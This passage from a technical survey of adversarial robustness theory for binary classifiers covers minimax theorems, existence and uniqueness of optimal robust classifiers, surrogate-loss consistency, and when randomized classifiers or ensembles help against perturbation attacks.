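For Euclidean space, they also state a version that allows any Lebesgue measurable set, meaning one that differs from a Borel set only by a set of zero volume. The proof shows that the points at distance exactly ε from a set have zero volume, so if the data have a density, it makes no difference whether these points are included. The theorem states that the adversarial risk is well defined without assuming a density, but without one the risk can be undefined. For example, suppose A is a subset of a line in the plane, so irregular that it has no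 well-defined length, and the negative inputs lie on a parallel line at distance ε. A has zero area, so the theorem allows it. But a disc of radius ε around a point on the first line touches the second line at a single point, so the part of A^ε on the second line is an exact copy of A, which has no well-defined probability.

In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) avoid the problem by requiring every move to be strictly shorter than ε. The enlarged set is then a union of open balls, which is open and therefore Borel. This can change the value of the game when the data sit at isolated points. If all negative inputs are at 0 and all positive inputs are at 2ε, an attacker who can move exactly ε can bring both classes to ε, while one limited to shorter moves cannot cause any errors for a classifier with its threshold at ε.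 In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) note that other researchers keep the closed ball because it recovers the ordinary classification problem when ε is 0.

### The minimax theorem in Euclidean space

Let v(A) = p(A^ε), which is the highest probability that any perturbed version of p gives to A. Pydi and Jog proved that v is a 2-alternating capacity, the property that Huber and Strassen had used to find least favourable distributions for statistical tests. The main inequality takes only a few steps. Enlarging a union gives the union of the enlargements, and a point near A ∩ B is near both A and B. Therefore

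$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\ \le\ p(A^\varepsilon\cup B^\varepsilon)+p(A^\varepsilon\cap B^\varepsilon)\ =\ v(A)+v(B).$$

The inequality can be strict. If A contains only the point 0, B contains only the point 1, and ε is 1, then A ∩ B is empty, but every point between 0 and 1 lies in both enlargements.

The adversarial risk has the same form as the worst-case error of a test in Huber and Strassen's theory, except that p₀ and p₁ are moved by at most ε instead of contaminated. Their theorem therefore gives a pair of least favourable distributions and a region A that is optimal both against this pair and against the most damaging attack. The min-max and max-min values are equal, and both players have strategies that attain this value without randomizing, although the attacker may have to split the mass at a single point.

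Huber and Strassen's pair is also worst for the defender at every threshold on the likelihood ratio, so the attacker can use the same perturbed distributions whatever the class frequencies are, although the defender's threshold changes with them. For the Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1, this attack moves each class towards the other by the full budget, as long as the budget is below 1.

This proof does not carry over to general metric spaces, where enlargement may not define a capacity. For spaces with midpoints, Pydi and Jog instead use optimal transport. They prove that D_ε, the share of mass that cannot be paired within 2ε, is the smallest total variation distance between a perturbed version of p₀ and a perturbed version of p₁. When the classes are equally frequent, the max-min value is therefore ½[1 − D_ε], which equals the min-max value.

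Strassen's theorem expresses D_ε as a supremum over sets, which may not be attained. The transport proof therefore does not guarantee an optimal classifier. It guarantees an optimal attack only when the classes are equally frequent. Both players can still come as close to the value as they like, so approximate equilibria of every precision exist. The paper's introduction claims exact equilibria for these spaces too, but its theorems do not prove that they exist.

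### Why a penalty removes the equilibrium

The game that Pinot and colleagues studied in 2020 has no pure equilibrium. Pydi and Jog attribute the difference to that game's penalty on the attacker's moves. Here, moves within the budget carry no penalty.

In the Gaussian example with a budget of 0.5, the attacker shifts all the data at equilibrium, but only about 15% of the moves turn a correct label into a wrong one. The other moves do not affect the error of the threshold at zero, but they keep that threshold optimal for the defender. Without them, the defender would find a strip near the boundary containing only one class and relabel it.

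With a penalty of 0.2 times the share of data moved, the attacker's payoff is 0.309 − 0.2 = 0.109 for moving all the data and 0.309 − 0.03 = 0.279 for moving only the useful 15%. The attacker prefers the selective attack under any positive penalty, and the defender then has a reason to change the classifier.

When the penalty is small, however, the old equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium of the new game. The threshold remains the defender's best reply to the full shift because the penalty does not depend on the classifier. By changing the attack, the attacker can gain at most the penalty saved, which is 0.17 in this example and approaches 0 as the penalty rate does.

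### Finding a limit for a sequence of classifiers

We can prove without a minimax theorem that an optimal classifier exists. The usual method takes a sequence of classifiers whose adversarial risks approach the infimum, and looks for a limit. But a sequence of sets may have no limit. For example, let Aₙ be the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1. As n grows, Aₙ breaks up into ever thinner intervals. In any subsequence, almost every number belongs to infinitely many of the sets and lies outside infinitely many others.

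Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, solved this problem by looking at the enlarged sets, on which the adversarial risk depends. In the example, once the intervals are narrower than ε, every enlarged set contains the whole interval from 0 to 1. In general, an enlarged set is a union of balls of radius ε, so it cannot break up into ever thinner pieces. Awasthi and colleagues proved that any sequence of enlarged sets in Euclidean space has a subsequence that converges everywhere except on a set of zero volume.

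Awasthi and colleagues assume that at least one class has a density, so that the exceptional set has zero probability for that class. The points that belong to infinitely many of the original sets in the subsequence then form an optimal classifier. The proof also enlarges and shrinks sets several times in a row, so they work with universally measurable sets, which have a probability under every completed distribution and stay universally measurable when enlarged. The version published at NeurIPS omits the density assumption, and the extended version adds it and corrects two other errors.

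The theorem also shows that some optimal classifier has a positive region in which every point belongs to a ball of radius ε that lies entirely inside the region. A point at the edge of its ball may still be vulnerable to attack, but the region has no isolated parts too small to protect any input. Such parts would only give the attacker somewhere to move negative inputs.

### Error plus a perimeter

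Bungert and colleagues solved the convergence problem by allowing limits that are not sets. They start by splitting the adversarial risk into the ordinary error and the additional error due to the attack:

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R_0(A)+w_0\,p_0(A^\varepsilon\setminus A)+w_1\,p_1\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\setminus A^c\big).$$

The last two terms measure the correctly labelled data in a strip along the boundary, negative data on one side and positive data on the other. Their sum divided by ε acts like a perimeter that gives more weight to the boundary where there are more data. In the Gaussian example with a budget of 0.5, the ordinary error is 0.159 and the correctly labelled data in the strip make up 0.150 of the total, so the adversarial risk is 0.309.

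This perimeter satisfies the same inequality for unions and intersections as a 2-alternating capacity. The inequality implies that if A and B are optimal, so are their union and intersection. Bungert and colleagues use this to show that there is a largest and a smallest optimal classifier.

The inequality also leads to a convex version of the problem. Let u(x) be a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that a randomized classifier labels x positive. For each threshold t, we get a deterministic classifier that labels x positive when u(x) is at least t. Bungert and colleagues' formula for the convex version implies that

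$$R_\varepsilon(u)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon\big(\{x: u(x)\ge t\}\big)\,dt.$$

Since the left side is an average of deterministic adversarial risks, at least one threshold has an adversarial risk no higher than that of u. In the three-point example, the coin flip between f₁ and f₂ has u = 1/2 to the left of −1/2 and to the right of 1/2, and u = 0 in between. A threshold up to 1/2 labels both outer regions positive, so the attacker can cause an error on every input and the adversarial risk is 1. A higher threshold labels everything negative and has an adversarial risk of 1/2. The average is 3/4, which is also the adversarial risk of the coin flip.

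Every sequence of functions with values between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that converges in the sense that its averages over any fixed region converge. The binary-digit sets converge in this sense to the constant 1/2, because for large n each set fills about half of any fixed interval. The limit is not a deterministic classifier, but we can get one by choosing a threshold.

This kind of convergence ignores changes on sets of measure zero, which can matter a great deal to an attacker. If a classifier labels everything positive except a single point, the attacker can cause every positive input within ε of that point to be misclassified by moving it there. Bungert and colleagues therefore solve the problem for an attacker who cannot use sets that have measure zero under a suitable reference measure. They then choose a version of the solution on which the ordinary attacker can do no more damage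 than the restricted one.

Their theorem covers attacks by open balls in a wide class of metric spaces and applies to finite data sets as well as to densities. Awasthi and colleagues cover closed balls, but only in Euclidean space and when one class has a density. For Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues also prove that some optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, even if the best classifier without an attack has a rough boundary.

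As the adversary's budget shrinks to zero, optimal classifiers approach the ordinary Bayes classifier. Earlier work measured the difference by the size of the region where the two disagree. That region can be tiny and still include a small patch of wrong labels far from the true boundary. Under conditions on the data distribution, Morris and Murray proved convergence in Hausdorff distance, which rules out such patches.

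### A minimax theorem for surrogate losses

A similar theorem holds for the surrogate losses used in training. Suppose a classifier computes a score f(x) and labels x positive when the score is above 0. The surrogate loss is φ(f(x)) for a positive input and φ(−f(x)) for a negative one, where φ is continuous, never increases, and approaches 0 as its argument grows. Cross-entropy corresponds to φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α)).

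With two classes, an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy on an input also pushes the score as far as possible towards the wrong label, so the problem that Robey and colleagues found with ten classes does not arise.

Frank and Niles-Weed proved a minimax theorem for these losses in 2024, which Frank (2025) restates in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Let Q₀ and Q₁ be perturbed versions of the two classes, weighted by their frequencies, and let η(x) be the probability that an attacked input found at x is positive. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is

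$$\inf_f R^\varepsilon_\varphi(f)=\max_{Q_0,Q_1}\int C_\varphi(\eta(x))\,d(Q_0+Q_1)(x),\qquad C_\varphi(\eta)=\inf_\alpha\big[\eta\,\varphi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)\big].$$

On the right, the attacker commits first, and the defender then picks the best score separately at each point, leaving a loss of C_φ. The theorem does not require φ to be convex. Both players have optimal strategies if the defender may use infinite scores, which are sometimes necessary because cross-entropy keeps falling as a correct score grows. The table gives C_φ for three surrogate losses and compares its value at a tie with the loss for a score of 0.

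| Loss | φ(α) | C_φ(η) | C_φ(1/2) | φ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−α)) | −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 2 min(η, 1 − η) | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp | hinge loss, capped at 1 | min(η, 1 − η) | 1/2 | 1 |

For cross-entropy, the attacker maximizes the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the attacked input. For the 0-1 error, the same formula holds with min(η, 1 − η). The ramp loss therefore has the same minimum as the adversarial risk, and the hinge loss has twice that minimum. Frank also proves that any attack optimal in the surrogate game is optimal in the 0-1 game.

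### When a low surrogate risk is misleading

Even if the two games share an optimal attack, training may not lead to a good classifier. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if, for every sequence of functions, the adversarial risk approaches its minimum whenever the adversarial surrogate risk does. Without an attack, a convex loss φ is consistent for all distributions exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss both meet this condition. In 2022 Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is consistent for all distributions under attack.

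In their counterexample, both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius ε. Let fₙ be −1/n at the centre and 1/n elsewhere. The attacker can move every positive input to the centre and every negative input away from it, so fₙ is always wrong and its adversarial risk is 1. Labelling everything positive would give a risk of 1/2. Yet the worst-case surrogate loss of fₙ is φ(−1/n) on every input, which approaches φ(0) as n grows. When the classes are identical, φ(0) is the lowest surrogate risk possible for a convex loss.

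The loss fails here because it assigns nearly the same value to a harmless score near zero and to one whose sign changes from point to point. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions exactly when C_φ(1/2) < φ(0). Under such a loss, a confident score has a lower expected loss than a score of 0 even when both labels are equally likely. The ramp loss meets this condition, but no convex loss does, because convexity makes the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) at least φ(0). A defender who uses a convex loss therefore has no guarantee of consistency for all distributions.

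### Uniqueness

Convex losses can still be adversarially consistent for particular distributions. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that when the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in a certain sense.

The usual notion of uniqueness, which ignores differences of probability zero, does not work here because such differences can change the adversarial risk. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, instead calls two optimal classifiers A₁ and A₂ equivalent if every Borel set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal. We can then relabel any part of the region where they disagree without increasing the adversarial risk. The optimal classifier is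 unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent.

For example, suppose the negative inputs have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, the positive inputs have density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1, and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.15. Labelling everything positive is optimal and has an adversarial risk of 0.10, because it misclassifies all the negative inputs. Labelling the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 negative, or any part of it, leaves the adversarial risk unchanged, because the positive inputs cannot reach the interval and the negative ones can all leave it. These classifiers are equivalent, but their errors without an attack differ. Labelling the whole interval negative lowers that error from 0.10 to 0.06.

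For data with a density and a positive budget, Frank proved that uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack creates no ties, meaning that the attacked inputs at which both labels are equally likely have total probability zero. At a tie, a score near 0 is optimal for a convex loss and can have either sign, as in the counterexample. Without ties, the surrogate loss favours one sign for the score at almost every attacked input.

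Frank worked out when uniqueness holds in several one-dimensional examples:

| Data | Budgets at which uniqueness fails |
|---|---|
| Two equally frequent Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and equal variances | every budget from 1 upwards |
| Two equally frequent Gaussians with equal means and different variances | none |
| Densities (1 + x)/6 for negative and (1 − x)/3 for positive inputs, for x from −1 to 1 | only √(3/2) − 1, about 0.22 |
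| Uniform inputs from −1 to 1, positive with probability 1/4 up to 0 and 3/4 above it | every positive budget |

In the first row, a budget of 1 lets the attacker make the classes identical, so always answering "positive" and always answering "negative" are both optimal. In the third row, the best classifier switches from a threshold to a constant label as the budget grows, and both are optimal only at the budget where the switch happens.

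The last row is more worrying because the data look harmless. Each input has a clearly more likely label, and without an attack the best classifier is a unique threshold at 0. But for budgets up to 1/3, any threshold between −ε and ε is optimal under attack. With a budget of 0.2, for instance, all these thresholds have an adversarial risk of 0.4, while their ordinary error ranges from 0.25 at the centre to 0.30 at either end. In this example, minimizing cross-entropy therefore does not guarantee a low adversarial risk at any positive budget, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier.

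To find such solutions, Frank showed that in one dimension every optimal classifier is equivalent to one whose positive and negative intervals are all longer than 2ε. In a shorter interval, the attacker can move almost any input out, so the interval protects nothing. Where the densities are continuous, each boundary must also satisfy an equation. At a point a where the label changes from negative to positive, the equation is

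$$w_1p_1(a+\varepsilon)=w_0p_0(a-\varepsilon),$$

with p₀ and p₁ now standing for the class densities. Moving the boundary slightly to the right then loses as many positive inputs as it saves negative ones. It is enough to compare the adversarial risks of the few classifiers that satisfy these conditions. There is no comparable general method in higher dimensions, and Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon's uniqueness result of 2026 belongs to the theory of three or more classes.

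### How close the surrogate must get

Consistency is a statement about limits, so it does not tell us how small the surrogate risk has to be. In the 2025 paper, Frank gave the first such bounds for the surrogate risks most common in adversarial training. Suppose some optimal attack in the surrogate game leaves the probability of the positive label at least κ away from 1/2 at almost every attacked input. Then

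$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R_\varepsilon^*\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_\varphi^\varepsilon(f)-R_{\varphi}^{\varepsilon,*}}{\varphi(0)-C_\varphi(\tfrac12-\kappa)},$$

where the stars mark the lowest possible values and the denominator must be positive. For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on two intervals at least 2ε apart, with a positive label having probability 1/4 on one and 3/4 on the other. The attacker gains nothing by moving the data, so κ is 1/4. For cross-entropy the denominator is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, and the whole factor is about 20. Training to within 0.001 of the lowest surrogate risk then guarantees an adversarial risk within 0.02 of the minimum.

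For a loss such as the ramp, the bound holds with κ = 0, so it covers every distribution. For a convex loss, the denominator shrinks to 0 as κ does. Avoiding near-ties in the original data is not enough, because the optimal attack can create ties, as it does in the last row of the table, where every input originally has a label probability of 1/4 or 3/4.

If the lowest adversarial risk is zero, the factor is 1/φ(0). For cross-entropy this is 1/log 2, the same factor as in the direct bound on adversarial risk by the average worst-case loss.

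Frank's most general bound requires only uniqueness, but it is weaker when the optimal attack leaves many inputs close to a tie. With cross-entropy, if the probability that an attacked input is within z of a tie is proportional to z, the bound shrinks roughly like the fourth root of the excess surrogate risk. Making the bound ten times tighter then requires bringing the surrogate risk about 10,000 times closer to its minimum. For two Gaussians with equal variances, the bound also gets worse as the budget approaches half the distance between the means, where uniqueness fails. Nobody has shown whether these rates are the best possible.

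## When randomization helps with two classes, 2022 to 2025

By 2022, Pinot et al. and Meunier et al. had argued for randomized classifiers, while Pydi and Jog had proved that the two-class game has an equilibrium in which the classifier is deterministic. These results appear to conflict partly because the 2020 game penalizes the attacker's moves.

In 2023, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explained most of the rest by looking at which classifiers the defender may use. They proved that for any randomized classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. They also found exactly when a mixture is more robust than every classifier in its base class. The two results are compatible because the deterministic classifier may lie outside the base class.

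### Replacing a coin flip with a threshold

Let h(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier labels x positive. For each threshold α between 0 and 1, let h^α be the deterministic classifier that labels x positive when h(x) > α. The threshold theorem is the same averaging formula that Bungert and colleagues' convex version of the problem implies:

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

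We can prove this one input at a time. Take a negative input, and suppose the highest value of h within the attacker's reach is 0.7. The randomized classifier then errs with probability 0.7. The attacker can fool h^α whenever some reachable point has h above α, so it can fool h^α for every α below 0.7, or 70% of the thresholds. For a positive input, suppose the lowest reachable value is 0.2. The randomized classifier then errs with probability 0.8, and the attacker can fool h^α for every α above 0.2, or 80% of the thresholds. Averaging over the data gives the formula, so some h^α has adversarial risk no higher than h's.

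Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the equation only for functions h that are continuous or take finitely many values. For other functions, they state that the left side is at least as large as the right. The argument above gives equality in general, because an extreme value that the attacker can approach but not reach affects only one threshold and so does not change the average.

In the three-point example, any threshold of 1/2 or more improves on a fair coin flip between f₁ and f₂, but with a biased coin the threshold may have to be higher. If the defender uses f₁ with probability 0.9 and f₂ with probability 0.1, there are three different threshold classifiers.

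| Threshold α | Region labelled positive | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | left of −1/2 and right of 1/2 | 1 |
| from 0.1 up to 0.9 | left of −1/2 | 1 |
| 0.9 and above | none | 1/2 |

The average is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1/2 = 0.95, the adversarial risk of the biased mixture. A majority vote, with its threshold at 1/2, would always give the same output as f₁ and have a risk of 1. The theorem guarantees that a good threshold exists, but that threshold need not be 1/2.

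The proof relies on the fact that, with only two labels, one number describes the whole distribution over labels. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* constructs data distributions with more than two classes for which randomizing significantly lowers the optimal adversarial risk.

### The matching-penny gap

Now consider a defender who may only use or mix the classifiers in a base class. Against a mixture μ, the attacker must choose a single point x′ for each input. Let V(x, y) be the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool at this input by attacking each one separately. Let S(x, y) be the largest total probability of classifiers that the attacker can fool with a single x′. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the difference the matching-penny gap:

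$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=V(x,y)-S(x,y).$$

The average of V over the data is the average adversarial risk of the classifiers in the mixture, and the average of S is the adversarial risk of the mixture itself. Therefore

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big].$$

The mixture beats every classifier in the base class if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big]\ >\ \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-\inf_{f}R_\varepsilon(f).$$

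The right side measures how much worse the mixture's members are, on average, than the best classifier available. If every member is optimal, any positive gap is enough. The condition is exact, but checking it is no easier than computing the mixture's adversarial risk, because computing S requires finding the worst attack on the mixture.

In the three-point example with a fair coin, the attacker can fool either classifier on a negative point but never both at once, so the gap there is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Moving a positive point to 0 fools both classifiers, so the gap there is 0. The average gap is 1/4, which accounts for the drop from 1 to 3/4.

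The gap can be as large as 1. Suppose all the data are at one point in the plane, labelled positive, and each classifier has a straight boundary at distance ε from it, with points on the boundary labelled negative. Each boundary touches the ε-ball at a single point, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of 1. But no two classifiers misclassify the same point in the ball, so choosing the boundary's direction uniformly at random gives an adversarial risk of 0. The gap is 0 if the positive regions are nested, for example when they are all enlargements of the same set. An attack that moves a negative input into the smallest region it can reach also moves it into all the larger ones.

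Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example with linear classifiers and a budget of 1. Half the data are positive and lie at (0, 1), and the negative half is split equally among (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3. The classifier g₁, which labels a point (u, v) positive when 0.8u + 0.6v + 0.45 > 0, reaches 1/3. So does its mirror image g₂, which has −0.8u in place of 0.8u. The table gives the worst-case probability of error at each point, and its last column adds a classifier that labels a point positive only when both g₁ and g₂ do.

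| Input | g₁ | g₂ | Fair coin flip | Positive only if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1), negative | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1), negative | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, −2), negative | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Adversarial risk** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

The gap comes from the point (0, −2), where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same move. The coin flip is the best mixture of linear classifiers. The classifier in the last column is the coin flip's threshold classifier for α from 1/2 upwards. It makes no errors, but it is not linear because its positive region is a wedge.

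### Closed classes

Mixing g₁ and g₂ would be pointless if the defender could use the wedge. More generally, for a mixture of finitely many classifiers with positive regions A₁, …, A_M, the threshold classifier h^α labels a point positive when the classifiers that label it positive have a total probability above α. For each group of classifiers whose total probability exceeds α, we take the intersection of their positive regions. The positive region of h^α is the union of these intersections.

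If the positive regions of the base class are closed under union and intersection, the class already contains h^α for every α below 1. By the threshold theorem, a finite mixture then cannot have a lower adversarial risk than the infimum over the base class. The class of all measurable classifiers meets this condition, and for that class the result also holds for infinite mixtures. This agrees with the existence results of Pydi and Jog and of Awasthi and colleagues. Two optimal unrestricted classifiers can therefore have a positive matching-penny gap only on a set of inputs with probability zero, because otherwise mixing them would give a risk below the optimum.

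Linear classifiers are not closed under intersection, since two half-planes usually intersect in a wedge. Relu networks of unlimited size are closed under both union and intersection. Suppose two networks have scores a and b and label an input positive when the score is above 0. The union of their positive regions is where max(a, b) is above 0, and a larger network can compute this maximum as b + relu(a − b). It can compute the minimum, which gives the intersection, in a similar way. With a fixed architecture, the larger network may not be available, so randomizing may help.

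### The cost of a deterministic replacement

For a randomized ensemble, which draws one of M classifiers for each input, the replacement is a weighted ensemble. It adds up the probabilities of the classifiers that vote "positive" and compares the total with the threshold α. At most 2^M thresholds give different classifiers, or M if all the probabilities are equal, so for a small ensemble we can try them all. The weighted ensemble stores the same networks but runs all M on every input, while the randomized ensemble runs only one. Written as a single network, the weighted ensemble is about M times as large as each member.

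For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, the replacement is a form of randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier reports the label that the underlying classifier gives most often under the noise. With two labels, this means a threshold of 1/2 on a label's probability, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues allow any threshold α. They conclude that some smoothed classifier is always at least as robust as noise injection. However, a smoothed network must estimate each label's probability from many noisy copies of the input, so its output is still slightly random if it draws new noise for each prediction.

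Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, remove this remaining randomness by drawing it in advance. They draw t independent samples of whatever random quantity the classifier uses, keep them fixed, and take a majority vote over the t resulting labels. If the randomized classifier's worst-case error on an input is below 1/2 − η, the vote at any given x′ is wrong with a probability that shrinks exponentially with t. To cover all permitted x′ at once, it is enough to take

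$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

samples, where |A| is the number of inputs the attacker can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the deterministic classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most

$$\frac{2R_\varepsilon(h)}{1-2\eta}+\delta .$$

The bound is a little more than double the original risk. The factor of two arises because the vote may always err on an input where the randomized classifier errs half the time. The threshold theorem avoids this loss by choosing the best threshold instead of 1/2, but it assumes we know the label probabilities exactly.

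The required number of samples is also very large for images. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so log |A| is about 8,700. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million samples.

In their experiment, Ahmadi and colleagues took a majority vote over only 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed random filters in its first layer. They were modifying a defence by Dong and Xu that draws some of these filters at random for every input. On CIFAR-10, the fixed version had an accuracy of 63.0% under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 runs of the original defence with new filters each time. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were 67.0% and 65.9%. The fixed version had an advantage in this comparison because it used 11 trained networks instead of one. AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack, so its weaker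 effect here suggests that the measured accuracies are too high.

### How much a mixture can gain

The extra computation needed for a deterministic ensemble is a practical reason to randomize. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how much a defender can gain from it, for any number of classes. Let two classifiers have adversarial risks R₁ and R₂, and let ρ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. If the defender uses the first with probability p, the matching-penny formula becomes

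$$R_\varepsilon(p)=pR_1+(1-p)R_2-\rho\,\min(p,1-p).$$

The mixture's adversarial risk, plotted against p, is two straight lines that meet at p = 1/2, so its minimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. A fair coin flip is the unique best choice if ρ > |R₁ − R₂|, and its adversarial risk is ½(R₁ + R₂ − ρ). Otherwise one of the classifiers alone is at least as good as any mixture. Vorobeychik and Li had found the same pattern for spam filters. With three classifiers, the defender needs to compare only ten sets of probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

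Uneven weights like those in the 2020 mixtures are therefore never the unique optimum for two classifiers. Those mixtures also paired a robust network with one that an attacker can almost always fool. If R₂ is 1, no mixture has an adversarial risk below the smaller of R₁ and 1/2.

For M classifiers with risks R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ R_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that

$$\min_{k}\frac{R_k}{k}\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(\mu)\ \le\ R_M .$$

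The lower bound holds because, at each input, the attacker can always fool at least the vulnerable classifier that the mixture is most likely to pick. If the risks are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the three ratios are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, so no mixture can have a risk below 0.25. The most promising mixture is then a coin flip between the first two classifiers.

The upper bound means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member, whereas a deterministic ensemble can be. For example, if three classifiers are each wrong on a different pair of three inputs, each has an error of 2/3, but their majority vote is wrong on all three.

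Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, a training method that adds networks one at a time, trains each on attacks against the current mixture, and updates the probabilities as it goes. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, under a version of the stronger attack that had revealed the weakness of the 2020 mixtures. The last column is for MRBoost, a method for training deterministic ensembles.

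| Type of network | One network | BARRE, four networks | MRBoost, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| Networks run per input | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The two kinds of ensemble are about equally robust, but the randomized one needs a quarter of the computation. Both are far from the theoretical limit. For five ResNet-20 networks with an adversarial risk of 0.58 each, the lower bound on the risk of a mixture would be 0.116, but a mixture of five independently trained ones had a risk of 0.54. A change to the input that fools one network usually fools the others too, so the matching-penny gap is small.

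### Attackers who can try again

Adversarial risk is the expected error on one attempt. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who may submit the same input N times and needs only one error. If a randomized classifier is right about the input with probability p and draws new randomness each time, it is right all N times with probability p^N. If it draws its randomness only once, that probability stays at p, because repeating the input cannot change its answer.

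Suppose p is 1 for half of the inputs and 0.9 for the other half. Both versions have an average accuracy of 95% on the first attempt. After 20 attempts, the randomized version is right every time on 56% of inputs, while the fixed version stays at 95% on average. Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. Their attacker resubmitted ordinary test images until the noise caused a mistake. The version with fixed noise did better at every number of noisy copies they tried, including the 100 used in the original method.

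Repeated attempts can also reverse the advantage of a mixture. In the four-point example, the coin flip between g₁ and g₂ has an adversarial risk of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for either classifier alone. If the attacker has two attempts, the chance of at least one success on each negative point rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The mixture's risk is then 3/8, which is worse than the 1/3 for either classifier alone. With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds wherever any classifier in the mixture is vulnerable, so the mixture is at least as vulnerable as its worst member.

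Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness is not what makes existing defences robust, even when the attacker gets only one attempt. They fixed the random noise in three defences and attacked the fixed and random versions with PGD. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the classifier used about five noisy copies of the input. The results were also nearly identical for a defence that cleans up images with an energy-based model, which scores how realistic an input is.

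The results for the third defence, DiffPure, are less clear. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean noisy images. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Accuracy rose to 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns, and with three it matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the cleaning step provides most of the robustness, but the drop of 21 percentage points with one fixed pattern is substantial.

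The bounds of Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest that much of this difference may not be real. If each pattern alone has an accuracy of 67%, two patterns can reach at most 83.5% and three at most 89%. They reach these limits only if the same images are vulnerable under every pattern and no single change to an image works against two patterns. The measured accuracies are so close to the limits that the attack on the randomized versions probably missed many changes that work against several patterns. This would fit the other claim in the paper's title, that randomness makes defences harder to evaluate.

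### Strategic classification

The threshold theorem can also fail with two labels if the other player has different goals. In strategic classification, people change their own data to get a favourable decision, such as loan approval. A person with features x who presents features z receives a payoff of f(z) − c(x, z), where f(z) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. The game is not zero-sum because everyone wants to be accepted, including people who deserve it, while the lender wants correct decisions.

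In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the lender announce a mixture of classifiers and draw one for each applicant. The applicant maximizes the average of f(z) over the draw, minus the cost. Randomizing can reduce cheating by making its reward uncertain.

For example, suppose half the applicants are qualified and have a record of 1, the other half are unqualified and have a record of 0, and changing a record costs 1. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so applicants who would otherwise be rejected will change their record if that guarantees acceptance. Every deterministic rule therefore ends up accepting everyone or no one, and has an error of 1/2. If the lender instead accepts a record of 1 with probability 0.49 and always rejects a record of 0, faking a record gains an applicant only 0.98 on average and costs 1. Unqualified applicants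 therefore keep their record of 0, and the lender's only mistake is to reject 51% of qualified applicants, which gives an overall error of 0.255.

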